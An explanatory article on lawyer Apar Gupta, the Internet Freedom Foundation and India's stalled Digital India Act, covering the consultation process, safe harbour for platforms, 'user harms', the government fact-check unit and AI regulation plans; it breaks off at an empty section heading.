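# Apar Gupta on the proposed Digital India Act and the regulation of AI

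## What was the Digital India Act, and who is Apar Gupta?

The Digital India Act was a law that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proposed in 2022 and 2023 to replace the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main statute on electronic records, online platforms and cybercrime. Officials and journalists also called it the Digital India Bill. MeitY wanted the new Act to cover much more than the old one, including online harassment, competition between app stores and "high-risk" artificial intelligence. The ministry set out the plan in a slide presentation and discussed it at two public meetings, but has never published a draft.

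Apar Gupta is a lawyer and the founder-director of the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights organisation in New Delhi. IFF agreed with MeitY that the IT Act was out of date, but Gupta and IFF objected to the breadth of the replacement and the way MeitY consulted on it.

### Gupta and the Internet Freedom Foundation

Gupta practises at the Delhi Bar and, as The Quint's *Apar Gupta* notes, wrote a commentary on the IT Act. His early clients included government departments, start-ups and large technology companies, according to *Apar Gupta* (2019), a profile by Ashoka, a network that funds social entrepreneurs. His first public interest case was for a cartoonist who challenged section 66A of the IT Act, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. He then joined the legal team for the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group that petitioned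 against the same section. The Supreme Court struck section 66A down in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, largely because its terms were so vague that nobody could tell what they prohibited. IFF's complaints about the Digital India Act also involve undefined terms.

Gupta also appeared as counsel in the case in which nine Supreme Court judges recognised a right to privacy, and in the challenge to Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system.

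Outside the courts, Gupta is best known for SaveTheInternet.in, a campaign that he and others launched in 2015 for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. More than a million people took part, many of them by emailing answers to a consultation paper from the telecom regulator. The regulator later banned differential pricing, in which providers charge less for some websites than for others. Reuters Institute's *Internet freedom and independent press in 2023* (2023) credits the campaign with stopping Free Basics, Facebook's scheme to offer free access to selected sites.

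IFF grew out of that campaign. Gupta and seven others launched it on 15 August 2016, according to the encyclopedia entry *Internet Freedom Foundation*. It files lawsuits, runs campaigns and sends submissions to ministries and parliamentary committees. When Ashoka profiled Gupta in 2019, IFF took no foreign money and relied on memberships and donations from within India, partly because Indian law restricts the political activity of groups with foreign funding. Gupta has also helped to draft three private member's bills (bills from MPs who are not ministers), according to Tech Policy Press' *Apar Gupta*.

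Gupta was IFF's first executive director, from 2018 to November 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Apar Gupta*, so he was running the organisation when MeitY held both of its meetings on the Act. His current title is founder-director, according to Open Magazine's *Gen Z rewrote the rules of political campaigning, says IFF's Apar Gupta* (July 2026). IFF issued most of its statements on the Digital India Act under its own name or that of one of Gupta's colleagues, and Gupta himself has made few public remarks on it.

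### The IT Act, intermediaries and safe harbour

Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000 to give electronic records, transactions and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. It was a law for e-commerce, as IFF told a parliamentary committee in July 2021 when it asked for an update, a submission it recalled in *Many mysteries of 'Digital India Bill'*, a post on its campaign site SaveOurPrivacy. In 2008 Parliament added new offences, including section 66A, and gave the legal immunity of online platforms roughly its present form, and the Act came to govern much of what Indians can read and post online.

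These platforms are "intermediaries", services that store or carry other people's content, such as telecom companies, search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Section 79 of the IT Act protects them from liability for what their users post, which lawyers call safe harbour. Raj's *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms* gives the usual reason for this protection, that Google could not reasonably check every YouTube video before it goes up and also answer in court for all of them.

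An intermediary keeps this immunity only if it does not initiate a message, select who receives it or modify it, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). It must also exercise due diligence and obey the government's rules, and it loses protection if it leaves unlawful material up after a court order or a government notice. The Supreme Court narrowed that last condition in the 2015 ruling that struck down section 66A. Under the ruling, a private complaint does not generally trigger the duty to remove content, so platforms need not judge for themselves what is legal.

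### Acts and rules

In India, a ministry writes many of the conditions of safe harbour, which gives it strong influence over what platforms do. It sets these conditions through rules, which it makes under powers granted by an Act. Unlike an Act, which needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament, rules take effect without a vote. The ministry must still lay them before Parliament, which can amend or annul them.

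CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* classes the 2021 IT Rules, which spell out the due diligence that intermediaries owe, as "subordinate legislation" under the IT Act. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that the government amended the rules in February 2026 to define AI-generated content and to make platforms remove deepfakes within three hours once a court or competent authority flags them. Passing a new statute is slower and less certain than amending rules. The same article reports that when S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, was asked in July 2026 when India might get a separate AI law, he said the ministry could prepare draft legislation but he could not comment on when it would come out.

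Rules can in turn make less formal documents binding. An official told Hindustan Times (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026) that the ministry might bring in a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, clarifications and codes of practice or risk legal action. MeitY could then bind a platform with a document that had not gone through Parliament or the rule-making process.

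MeitY wanted the Digital India Act to "evolve through rules that can be updated". Leaving more of the Act's substance to rules would have meant that Parliament itself voted on less of it.

### Three articles of the Constitution

Ministries and Parliament alike have to stay within the Constitution, and MeitY's own slides singled out three of its articles.

Article 14 guarantees equality before the law and the equal protection of the laws. Indian courts also read it as barring arbitrary state action.

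Article 19 gives citizens several freedoms, including freedom of speech and expression. The state may restrict speech by law, but the restriction must be reasonable and serve one of the purposes the article lists, such as public order, the security of the state or the prevention of defamation.

Article 21 forbids the state from depriving anyone of life or personal liberty except through a procedure set by law. It does not mention privacy, but the nine judges in the privacy case held in 2017 that it protects privacy too. Nishith Desai Associates' *2025* (2026) puts the gap between that judgment and an operational data protection law at nearly a decade.

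MeitY cited the three articles under the heading "Accountable Internet", where it called for "accountability for upholding Constitutional rights of the citizens". It did not specify whether the state, companies or both would be accountable. The omission is significant for IFF, which wanted the new law to rest on constitutional rights.

### The presentation of 9 March 2023

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state (a junior minister) at MeitY, had been calling for a "modern digital law" since February 2022 and was using the name Digital India Act by that April. He officially announced the replacement of the IT Act at a consultation in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, according to Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Explained* (2023). MeitY released the slides the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act* (2023). They remain the fullest public statement of what the Act was to contain.

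MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023) made the case for a new law by comparing India's internet in 2000 and 2023. In 2000 India had 5.5 million internet users and, by the ministry's count, one type of intermediary. By 2023 it had 850 million users, and its intermediaries included online shops, social media, streaming services, games and AI. The ministry argued that the dangers had changed too, from hacking and ordinary cybercrime to stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and disinformation.

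An annex listed what MeitY thought the IT Act lacked:

- comprehensive provisions on user rights, trust and safety
- recognition of newer harms and cybercrimes
- separate approaches to harmful content and illegal content
- adequate rules for emerging technology, high-risk automated decisions and digital monopolies
- adequate principles of data protection
- a single coordinated regulator, with dedicated investigators and quick adjudication
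- a coordinated response to cybersecurity incidents

Much of this is hard to dispute, and IFF did not dispute that the Act needed an overhaul. But the list covers fields that other countries often divide among separate statutes and regulators. MeitY also presented "global standard cyber laws" as a catalyst for a trillion-dollar digital economy by 2025-26, and its objectives included faster innovation as well as the protection of citizens' rights.

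The ministry gave the Act five goals: an open internet; online safety and trust; accountability and quality of service; an adjudicatory mechanism; and new technologies. The adjudicatory mechanism was to be a specialised body for online civil and criminal offences that was easy to reach and provided timely remedies.

The proposed Act had ten parts. It opened with a preamble and a statement of principles and closed with miscellaneous provisions. The seven parts in between covered digital government, the open internet, online safety and trust, intermediaries, accountability, the regulatory framework, and emerging technologies. The part on online safety and trust also covered "user harm", the ministry's umbrella term for injuries that people suffer online. The part on emerging technologies included the risks they bring and the guard rails they need.

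MeitY gave details on only some of these. Open internet, which was mostly about competition and fair access to markets, had its own slides, as did online safety, accountability and intermediaries. On the slide about intermediaries, the ministry asked whether they should have safe harbour at all. Emerging technologies had no slide of their own, and the proposal to define and regulate high-risk AI was one bullet point under online safety. MeitY offered no draft clauses or definitions, so readers could tell which subjects the Act would cover but not what it would require.

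MeitY also planned the Digital India Act and its rules as part of a larger set of measures, alongside a Digital Personal Data Protection Act, a National Data Governance Policy and amendments to the Indian Penal Code on cybercrime. Parliament passed the data protection law in August 2023, and the government issued its implementing rules in November 2025, with obligations phased in until May 2027 (Nishith Desai Associates, 2026). Parliament also replaced the Penal Code with a new criminal code that came into force in July 2024.

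### What became of the bill

MeitY's last slide listed the steps in order: a comparative study of other countries' laws, a draft bill, consultations with experts and the public, a note for the cabinet, and then the Act. A second consultation followed in Mumbai in May 2023. The Leaflet then reported that a draft was due in the first week of June.

Chandrasekhar had given earlier dates. In April 2022 he said a concept note and proposals could come as early as that May. In October 2022 he predicted an Act "for discussion" by early 2023, and in December he expected the bill to go to Parliament together with the data protection bill. June 2023 also passed without a draft. On 21 July an opposition MP asked about the bill's main provisions, and Chandrasekhar's written reply, MeitY's *Provisions of Digital India Bill and Data Protection Bill* (2023), confirmed that the ministry had published no draft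 for comment. The data protection bill, by contrast, had been public since the previous year.

The ministry may well have some text of the bill. In an undated headline on the government's Digital India website, Chandrasekhar announces that the draft "is ready, will be out soon". Compad's *Digital India Bill to be introduced by next government* reports that he later left the bill to the next government, saying it needed extensive consultation and was unlikely to pass before the coming election. The election was held in 2024, and Chandrasekhar did not return to the ministry.

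His successors showed little urgency. In January 2025 Krishnan told Grover that the existing law on AI and intermediaries was satisfactory for the moment (*Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*, 2025). At the end of that year Singh reported that the government still meant to handle AI with the laws it had (*India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*, 2025).

The government's position on AI changed in mid-2026. In June, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, said India needed a new law for AI because the IT Act dated from a different world. Chandrasekhar had said something similar about the internet in general four years earlier. On 9 July Krishnan announced that stakeholder discussions and drafting would begin, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. It is unclear whether this law will stand alone. An earlier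 column in the same series, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), said the government might fold it into the long-delayed overhaul of the IT Act.

The Act of 2000 is still in force, and the government is considering piecemeal changes to it. In November 2026 officials were discussing whether to withdraw safe harbour from platforms that rank content by algorithm, which would need Parliament's approval, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. As of early December 2026, MeitY has published no draft of the Digital India Act. A newer consultation paper is also late. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to release it within a month, and that by 6 December the ministry was attributing the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

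## How was the law being made, and why did Gupta object?

The day after the Bengaluru meeting, Gupta asked for more deliberation on the Digital India Act's objectives in a three-minute NDTV television clip, *Need More Deliberations On Digital India Act Objectives* (2023). He added, "It is trying to do a lot of things at the same time."

His other recorded remark dates from 19 May 2023, the day of MarketsNama, a Delhi conference organised by the technology news site MediaNama. IFF's policy staff cited it two months later in a briefing for MPs, *Parliamentarians' Guide to Digital Rights in India* (Panjiar and Jaiswal, 2023). They wrote that critics found the consultation "lacking coherence in its vision", with a footnote naming Gupta and the title "Current Digital India Act consultations lack coherence". The guide does not give his reasoning, and MediaNama's *Event Report* (2023) lists his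 colleague Tanmay Singh as IFF's speaker and does not mention Gupta. By 19 May, MeitY had held only the Bengaluru meeting. The Mumbai meeting followed on 23 May, according to The Legal 500.

Gupta's colleagues Tejasi Panjiar and Prateek Waghre, who both worked on policy at IFF, explained the objection to breadth more fully in Frontline. They argued that a single framework for so many different harms and businesses could strike a poor balance between them. They also expected it to overlap with the work of existing regulators in e-commerce, finance, competition and consumer protection. MeitY wanted the new Act to cover app stores, for example, but the Competition Commission of India had already fined Google in October 2022 for abusing its dominance through the Play Store and Android, as Scroll.in's *The proposed Digital India Bill may change the internet* reports. A second law on the same conduct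 would have to specify which body was in charge.

Chandrasekhar saw the breadth as an advantage. In Mumbai he said the Act was meant to harmonise everything in the technology sector, according to *Government holds dialogue on principles of Digital India Act*. He had some grounds for this, since participants at MarketsNama complained that existing classifications of online businesses led to conflicts between ministries. But drafters can only harmonise laws if they have worked out where those laws conflict, and MeitY had not published an analysis of this.

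### A year of unofficial announcements

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) had been complaining about the process since before the first meeting. On 17 November 2022 it wrote to MeitY asking for transparent consultations on the Digital India Act and the data protection bill (*Our letter to MeitY*). Its fullest account of the problem, the "Many mysteries" post on SaveOurPrivacy, collects what ministers and officials had told the press up to January 2023.

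One complaint was that Chandrasekhar's predicted dates kept shifting. In December 2022 an unnamed official told the channel CNBC-TV18 that the ministry would probably miss its year-end deadline. The dates continued to slip after IFF wrote the post. On the day of the Bengaluru meeting, Chandrasekhar said that a draft was likely in April and that the bill could go to Parliament in July, NDTV reported. By 1 May the draft was another two or three months away, according to Lokmat Times' *Govt to meet stakeholders again to make Digital India Act more inclusive* (2023).

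IFF also objected that most articles about the bill quoted unnamed MeitY officials, so readers could not check the information or hold anyone to it. IT for Change, another Indian digital rights group, described the same thing in *Scoping a new law for India's digital economy* (2023), the agenda for a roundtable it held with a think tank and an industry body. IT for Change wrote that the Bengaluru meeting came after almost a year of reports citing "several official and unofficial sources".

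Meanwhile the reported scope of the bill kept growing. IFF listed the subjects by the date on which the press first linked them to it:

- July 2022: AI, blockchain, "deliberate" misinformation and doxxing
- November 2022: the metaverse
- December 2022: quantum computing, "fake news", AI-based platforms, e-commerce, fact-checking portals, social media companies, content against national security, digital fraud and streaming services
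- January 2023: data storage, online gaming, catfishing (luring people with a false identity), cyberbullying of children, gaslighting, identity theft and impersonation

According to Index on Censorship's *Looking forward* (2024), IFF later extended the list to June 2023, by which time it included religious incitement and apps with an "addictive impact".

This list of press reports cannot show whether the ministry's plan was growing or officials were just disclosing more of it. Some of the leaks were accurate. Inc42 reported that in Bengaluru Chandrasekhar himself named catfishing, gaslighting, doxxing and cyberbullying among the harms that called for a new mechanism. IFF's complaint holds whether or not the plan was growing, because people outside the ministry had no text to compare with the reports.

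A news report described a discussion paper circulating inside MeitY, which found that user harm, security and child safety needed a "legislative response". The ministry did not release the paper. IFF said that without it, it could not tell how the ministry assessed "user harms", the category on which much of the Act would be based.

### The process IFF asked for

IFF wanted MeitY to begin with a white paper, or a series of them, written with independent experts. For each harm the government wanted to address, the paper would set out the options considered, the government's position on each and the results of any cost-benefit analysis. A draft bill would follow, with at least 30 days for public comment. MeitY would publish the comments and let people respond to them. IFF also asked for the minutes and position papers of the working groups involved, arguing that the Right to Information Act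 already requires public authorities to publish such material without being asked.

Some of this was existing government policy. In February 2014, the central government adopted the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, which requires its ministries to publish a proposed law for public comment for at least 30 days before they seek the cabinet's approval. But Parliament never enacted the policy, so a ministry that skips a step does not break a statute.

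IFF pointed to Britain's Online Safety Bill and the European Union's Digital Services Act, both of which regulate online platforms, as models of a better process. The British and European dates below are from IFF's comparison.

| | UK Online Safety Bill | EU Digital Services Act | Digital India Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public consultation | April to July 2019, on a white paper | June to September 2020 | March 2023, on slides |
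| First published text | May 2021 | December 2020 | None by December 2026 |
| Scrutiny of the text | Joint committee of both Houses in 2021, then 17 committee sittings in 2022 | Public feedback until March 2021, political agreement in April 2022 | None |

In the Indian column of its own table, IFF put only "Maybe 30 days (?)".

IFF slightly overstated the European case by describing three years of negotiations, when its own dates run from June 2020 to October 2022. It conceded that both laws had faults despite long consultation, but argued that British and European critics could find those faults in a text and that their governments had to answer them in writing. Britain published a full response to comments on its white paper in December 2020, five months before it published a draft bill.

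Namrata Maheshwari of Access Now, an international digital rights group, told Scroll.in that MeitY seemed to want most of the work done in 2023, and that a good draft might need longer. More than three years later, there is still no draft.

### How open were the meetings?

Waghre complained that the location and timing of the Bengaluru meeting became public only when Chandrasekhar tweeted them the evening before. People outside the city would have struggled to attend at such short notice. But Inc42's *Will Begin Consultations On Basic Tenets Of Digital India Bill* had already given the date and the city, so the tweet added only the venue and the hour. Some people also had invitations, according to siliconindia's *IT MoS to contact stakeholders on Digital India Bill in Bengaluru*.

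About 300 people attended the first consultation meeting, MeitY released the slides the next day, and a similar number came to the second meeting, so the consultation was not closed. Chandrasekhar also had a reasonable answer to the complaint that there was nothing to read. He told the news agency PTI that the government was consulting for the first time on the "principal architectural design of legislation", and that the discussion would produce the draft. Asking people what a law should do before drafting it gives them more influence than asking them to correct a finished text. Chandrasekhar promised another 45 to 60 days of consultation on the draft, which was longer than IFF had requested.

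His claim to be first is doubtful, because the Department of Telecommunications put out a consultation paper in 2022 before publishing its draft telecom bill. That consultation also helps explain IFF's insistence on white papers and published comments. The department received about 500 pages of responses and did not release them, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Draft Telecommunications Bill Fails to Democratize the Telecom Sector*. It published the bill three weeks after the deadline. The bill's most important change was a much wider definition of "telecommunication services", which the department had neither signalled nor explained in the consultation paper.

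MeitY handled the data protection bill in a similar way. It published a draft on 18 November 2022, the day after IFF's letter, with a notice that it would not disclose the submissions it received. Waghre said that people could once obtain such submissions through right to information requests, but that the government had refused those requests for both bills. After the data protection bill became law, Gupta said in a November 2023 talk that the new Act restricted what the government could disclose in response to such requests, the Reuters Institute reported.

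The government told Parliament less about the Digital India Act than it told the press. In March 2023 an MP, Sulata Deo, asked about the bill's status and when the government would introduce it. Chandrasekhar's reply, MeitY's *Digital India Bill* (2023), is dated 24 March, two weeks after he had told PTI to expect a draft in April. It gives no date for the bill and does not mention the Bengaluru meeting. It confirms that the ministry had published no draft, describes the 2014 policy and states that the government follows that policy for all its legislative proposals. IFF would dispute this, given what happened to the comments on the telecom paper.

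The MP who asked about the bill's main provisions in July also asked whether it would regulate fact-checkers. MeitY replied that, with no draft published, these questions "do not arise". Yet in June an NDTV headline, on a story cited in IFF's briefing, had Chandrasekhar saying the bill would ban 11 types of content. If the minister knew enough to tell a broadcaster that, he could have told Parliament too. The July reply also said the 2014 policy requires publication before a bill goes to Parliament, which is looser than the ministry's description in March, when it said publication was due before a bill goes to the cabinet. Ministers are less committed to the text at that earlier stage, so comments have a better chance of changing it.

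The dispute over procedure has outlasted the Digital India Act. In April 2026 Gupta attended a MeitY consultation on changes to the IT Rules, after which IFF again accused the ministry of not following the 2014 policy. The Federal's *Activists slam MeitY's IT Rules consultation with 'spare' civil society participation* reports that company representatives attended the session for civil society, even though the ministry had already met industry separately.

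### Who would write the details?

Even a well-run consultation on the bill might have settled little, because MeitY intended to leave much of the detail to later rules. In its slides, the ministry proposed a "principles and rules-based approach". According to Panjiar and Waghre, the Act would set out governing principles, and the ministry would then make rules for particular sectors or themes. They said separate rules might cover AI, gaming, e-commerce, streaming services, advertising technology, search engines and fact-checking portals. Companies in those fields would have had to wait for the rules to learn what the law required of them.

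Neither of Gupta's recorded remarks on the Act deals with this point. Waghre made the argument for IFF in March 2023, using the telecom and data protection bills as evidence. He told Scroll.in that both bills centralised authority in the national government and gave the executive "discretionary power" to prescribe rules. He expected the Digital India Act to do the same, though he said he was willing to keep an open mind. The telecom and data protection bills both became law that year. Parliament passed the telecom bill within three days of its introduction, according to Internet Freedom Foundation's *Parliamentarian's Guide to Digital Rights* (2024), and so had little time to examine the powers it was granting.

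Sur (2023), in *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions*, reported that Sunil Abraham of Meta, which owns Facebook, had warned against executive discretion in the Act, as IFF had. Gupta had campaigned against the company's Free Basics scheme in 2015, before IFF existed, but a company that has built its systems around one set of rules has its own reasons to oppose letting a ministry change them quickly.

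MeitY's use of the IT Act gave critics a recent example. On 6 April 2023, less than a month after the Bengaluru meeting, the ministry amended the IT Rules to provide for a government fact-check unit that could label online content about the central government "fake", "false" or "misleading". Platforms that failed to act on its findings risked losing their safe harbour. MeitY introduced this significant restriction on political speech without a vote in Parliament. The Bombay High Court struck it down in 2024. Parliament's power to amend or annul rules is supposed to be the safeguard. But Panjiar and Jaiswal wrote in July 2023 that the government had still not put the original 2021 rules before the Lok Sabha, the lower house, although parliamentary procedure requires it to do so within 15 sitting days.

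The government's case for rules is that technology moves faster than Parliament. Chandrasekhar said in March 2022 that 22 years "in the internet age is like three centuries". In Bengaluru he said the new law had to last ten years and be "future-proof", and he estimated that the internet had become a hundred times more complex in five years. The problem is real, though the hundredfold figure is rhetorical. The IT Act went eight years before its first major overhaul, and a statute that listed the AI products of early 2023 would by now be badly out of date.

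Rules also have an advantage over the informal guidance ministries give when they have no suitable rules, because a company can read a rule and challenge it in court. Participants at MarketsNama complained that India's cybersecurity requirements were scattered across FAQs, briefings and informal meetings, and asked the government to put them into formal rules.

The need for speed justifies some delegation, but it is a much better argument for delegating technical details than basic choices about rights. A ministry may need to revise a labelling standard every year, but it does not need the same freedom to decide which kinds of speech are harmful or which companies lose their immunity. IFF wanted the Act itself to tie those decisions to constitutional principles. Chandrasekhar was less firm about this distinction. Speaking in 2024 about the power of large technology companies, he said the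 "asymmetry needs to be legislated", or at the very least dealt with through rules under the new law, Index on Censorship reported.

The British bill that IFF held up as a model also gave ministers powers to make rules. When the UK government published its draft in May 2021, it attached a Delegated Powers Memorandum, which lists each power and the reason for it, so that Parliament could question each one separately. MeitY could have produced something similar for the Digital India Act without giving up the flexibility it wanted.

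## What did the plan say about user harms and safe harbour, and what was wrong with it?

MeitY wanted the Digital India Act to tackle a long list of "user harms", and it questioned whether the platforms where these occur should keep their legal immunity. IFF objected that the ministry had never defined "user harm". Others warned that platforms without immunity would delete lawful posts to protect themselves. Without a draft bill, MeitY settled neither question, but it has since pursued much of the same agenda by amending the IT Rules.

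### The list of harms

MeitY scattered its examples across several slides without sorting them. They fall roughly into three groups, though the boundaries are blurred:

| Type of conduct | MeitY's examples |
|---|---|
| Already criminal, at least in serious forms | Hacking, phishing, stalking, revenge porn, cyber-flashing, defamation, "salami slicing" (stealing tiny sums from many accounts) |
| Often lawful but hurtful | Trolling, gaslighting, catfishing without fraud, doxxing, some cyberbullying |
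| Contested speech | "Fake news", disinformation, hate speech |

Two other entries, "dark web" and "women and children", are not harms at all.

These groups of harms need different laws. Phishing is already a crime, so a new offence would add little, and the victim mostly needs the police or a court to act quickly. MeitY's proposed adjudicatory body might have helped with that. For trolling or gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own judgement), Parliament would have to decide how bad the behaviour must be before the law applies. For "fake news", somebody has to decide what is true, and the government has an interest in that decision when the post is about the government.

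In Bengaluru, Chandrasekhar said the idea was that "what is currently legal but harmful is made illegal and harmful", Index on Censorship reported. That fits poorly with MeitY's complaint that the IT Act lacked separate approaches to harmful and illegal content. A government can reduce a harm without banning it, as MeitY proposed to do with age limits on addictive apps and a ban on tracking children for advertising. A ban on speech must also satisfy Article 19 of the Constitution, which does not list falsehood or hurt feelings among the grounds for restricting speech. Parliament would have to tie a ban on "fake news" to a listed ground, such as public order.

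In its SaveOurPrivacy post, IFF had already asked MeitY to explain what it meant by "user harms" in the Indian context. The slides that followed in March 2023 gave examples but no definition. The lack of a definition also affected AI, because the ministry planned to regulate AI on the basis of user harm.

Vague offences can do damage even after a court strikes them down. According to MediaNama's report on MarketsNama, police filed more cases under section 66A after the Supreme Court struck it down than in the five years before.

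MeitY was also unclear about whether platforms removed too much or too little. One of its slides said that YouTube had removed 5.6 million videos and WhatsApp had banned 9.7 million Indian accounts, each in a single quarter of 2022, and added "that's not enough!" On another slide, MeitY cited free speech as a reason for the law to regulate platforms' "discretionary moderation of fake news". Chandrasekhar said that no platform could violate fundamental speech rights, but that "weaponisation of disinformation is not the same as free speech", according to The Hindu (2023). These positions are compatible if the law, rather than the company, determines what platforms remove, but MeitY did not specify who would apply that law to individual posts.

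### How section 79 works

Section 79 protects an intermediary from civil and criminal liability for users' posts, but not for what it publishes itself. According to *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, by Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan, the intermediary must have no part in choosing messages or their content, must follow the IT Rules, and must remove unlawful material on official notice and preserve the evidence. It also must not aid, abet or induce the unlawful act. A service that only provides access to a communication system is exempt from the condition about messages.

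An intermediary must remove material when it has "actual knowledge" of the material or receives a government notice. In *Shreya Singhal* the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean a court order, so an intermediary risks its immunity if it ignores a government notice, but not if it ignores a user's complaint.

Amendments in force since 15 November 2025 allow only officers of certain ranks to issue these notices and require the government to review them every month, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised framework for takedown notices to online intermediaries* (2025). The same amendments formalised Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments send notices, according to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026). IFF expected Sahyog to become "the primary censorship tool" because it is quick and involves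 no hearing or independent committee.

The government can also order content blocked under section 69A of the IT Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. Users or intermediaries are generally entitled to notice and a hearing, except in emergencies, but the orders are confidential. An intermediary that disobeys an order faces a fine, and those responsible face up to seven years in prison.

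Losing immunity under section 79 does not make a platform guilty of anything. Somebody still has to bring a case and prove that the post was unlawful, that the platform was liable for hosting it, and that safe harbour did not apply. When Kakkar and colleagues wrote, no Indian court had definitively held a platform liable for a user's unlawful post. But Indian law has many content offences, and a foreign social network with more than five million Indian users must have local officers who may be personally liable. These risks give a cautious company good reason to avoid testing its position in court.

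### The case against safe harbour

Chandrasekhar argued that safe harbour assumed platforms had no control over what users posted, and asked whether it was still necessary. His main argument was that platforms now curate content by choosing which posts to show people. In *Safe Harbour Protection*, Dhawan (2023) summarised the government's view as being that platforms are no longer "dumb pipes", and then argued against it.

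MeitY also pointed out that intermediaries range from search engines to telecom companies, and it wanted separate rules for each class. One immunity for all of them does look crude, because a telecom company carries a message without reading it, while a social network's software may show a post to a million people.

Officials made the curation argument again in November 2026, when they discussed cutting back safe harbour. One told Business Standard that only peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with content would be exempt. Another asked who should be responsible if a platform inadvertently showed explicit material to a child.

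This is a good argument for holding platforms liable for what they promote, but a much weaker one for holding them liable for what they merely store. A platform plays a more active part when it recommends a defamatory post to strangers than when a user finds the post by looking up a friend's page. Parliament could treat the two cases differently, but MeitY did not distinguish between them when it asked whether there should be safe harbour "at all".

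### Why critics wanted to keep it

Dhawan, who worked at a research centre at National Law University Delhi, argued that platforms without safe harbour would remove far too much. They are not courts and cannot judge the legality of millions of posts. They also have a reason to remove posts when in doubt, because removal costs almost nothing and defending a post may mean a lawsuit. The government suggested that platforms could take disputes with users to court, but a platform trying to save money has little reason to do that for a stranger's post.

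Complainants would also have an incentive to abuse the system, because nobody penalises them for frivolous requests. Dhawan cited a study by the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, which found that platforms complied with takedown requests without checking whether they were valid. In a copyright dispute, the music company T-Series sent MySpace its entire catalogue as a takedown request. When the United States weakened safe harbour for content related to sex trafficking in 2018, platforms removed lawful material, including some that would have helped victims.

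The American case is the most relevant because the legislature there reduced immunity. The MySpace dispute arose while the company still had safe harbour, so it mainly shows what happens when private complaints count as notice. It is still a fair warning, because without safe harbour every complaint would carry a legal threat.

The over-removal argument does not help someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video and who needs it removed within hours. In November 2026 officials were also considering letting people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and non-consensual images of themselves. That would address the most urgent cases without ending platforms' immunity for other content.

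Speakers and participants at MarketsNama all stressed the need for safe harbour, partly for commercial reasons, since small companies and start-ups could not check everything users posted. They also wanted to separate safe harbour from "positive duties", such as publishing transparency reports, keeping a contact officer in India and labelling promoted content. At present the government enforces such duties by threatening to remove a platform's immunity, so a company that files a report late could lose its defence in an unrelated case about a user's post. It would be more proportionate for a regulator to fine the company for the late report, and the regulator would not have to wait for someone to sue.

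Google, Salesforce and Mozilla supported the event, and many participants worked for companies that benefit from safe harbour, so it is not surprising that they agreed it should be kept. The proposal to separate the duties is more persuasive, because it would leave companies with obligations that a regulator could enforce.

The report also recommended keeping generative AI under safe harbour "for now", because it is "merely based on information available to it". This reason is weak because a chatbot composes its answer, whereas section 79 protects services that handle other people's content. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does, according to the news agency ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That leaves the status of any particular chatbot open.

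### Illustration: a disputed death toll

Suppose a woman posts that the central government has undercounted the deaths in a flood, and cites figures from two hospitals. Another user reports the post as false, and the platform does not know that she is right.

With safe harbour, the complaint does not endanger the platform's immunity. The platform can leave the post up, label it or remove it under its own policies. But if an authorised official sends a takedown notice, the platform has to act quickly or risk losing its immunity. Safe harbour therefore protects her much better against other users than against the state.

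Without safe harbour, the platform has to judge whether the post is unlawful, and do the same for every other complaint it receives. Her post earns the platform almost nothing and a court case would be expensive, so the platform deletes it, and she may never learn why.

Suppose the ministry advises platforms to act against posts that contradict official flood figures, and makes compliance a condition of immunity. The platform no longer needs to consider whether the user is right. It removes the post because the ministry disagrees with it, even though the ministry is defending its own figures.

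Real advisories can be milder than this. In October 2026, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). It asked for labels, context and awareness campaigns, and said platforms' actions had to comply with the IT Act and Rules.

### Gupta on criminalising disinformation

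In a November 2023 talk at the Reuters Institute, Gupta said that a new law making it a crime to spread disinformation "in isolation" would be "somewhat counterproductive", especially in post-colonial countries like India, where the application of the law "quite often is partisan". He was not speaking about the Digital India Act specifically, but his objection applies to Chandrasekhar's plan to make harmful speech illegal.

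Gupta accepted that disinformation was a serious problem, but he worried that officials would prosecute the government's critics and ignore its supporters, which better drafting could limit but not prevent. As an alternative, he proposed public broadcasting "with autonomy from institutions", which would also strengthen the social values that disinformation threatens. This might give people a source they trust, but it would take years to build and could not stop a false rumour during a riot. The government would also have to give up control of the broadcaster, and Gupta's account of its treatment of the press suggests that it would be reluctant.

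### The fact-check unit

In April 2023, the government moved to police false claims about itself without a new Act, by amending the IT Rules to provide for a fact-check unit. The amendment put platforms in the position described in the flood example. Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian, and several news organisations challenged it in the Bombay High Court.

In January 2024, one judge voted to strike the provision down and another voted to uphold it. A third judge, Justice Chandurkar, sided against the government. According to IFF, he found that the amendment fell outside both of the rule-making powers in the IT Act that might have supported it. The government's appeal was pending before the Supreme Court in spring 2026, according to SFLC.in (2026), another digital rights group.

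### The February 2026 rules

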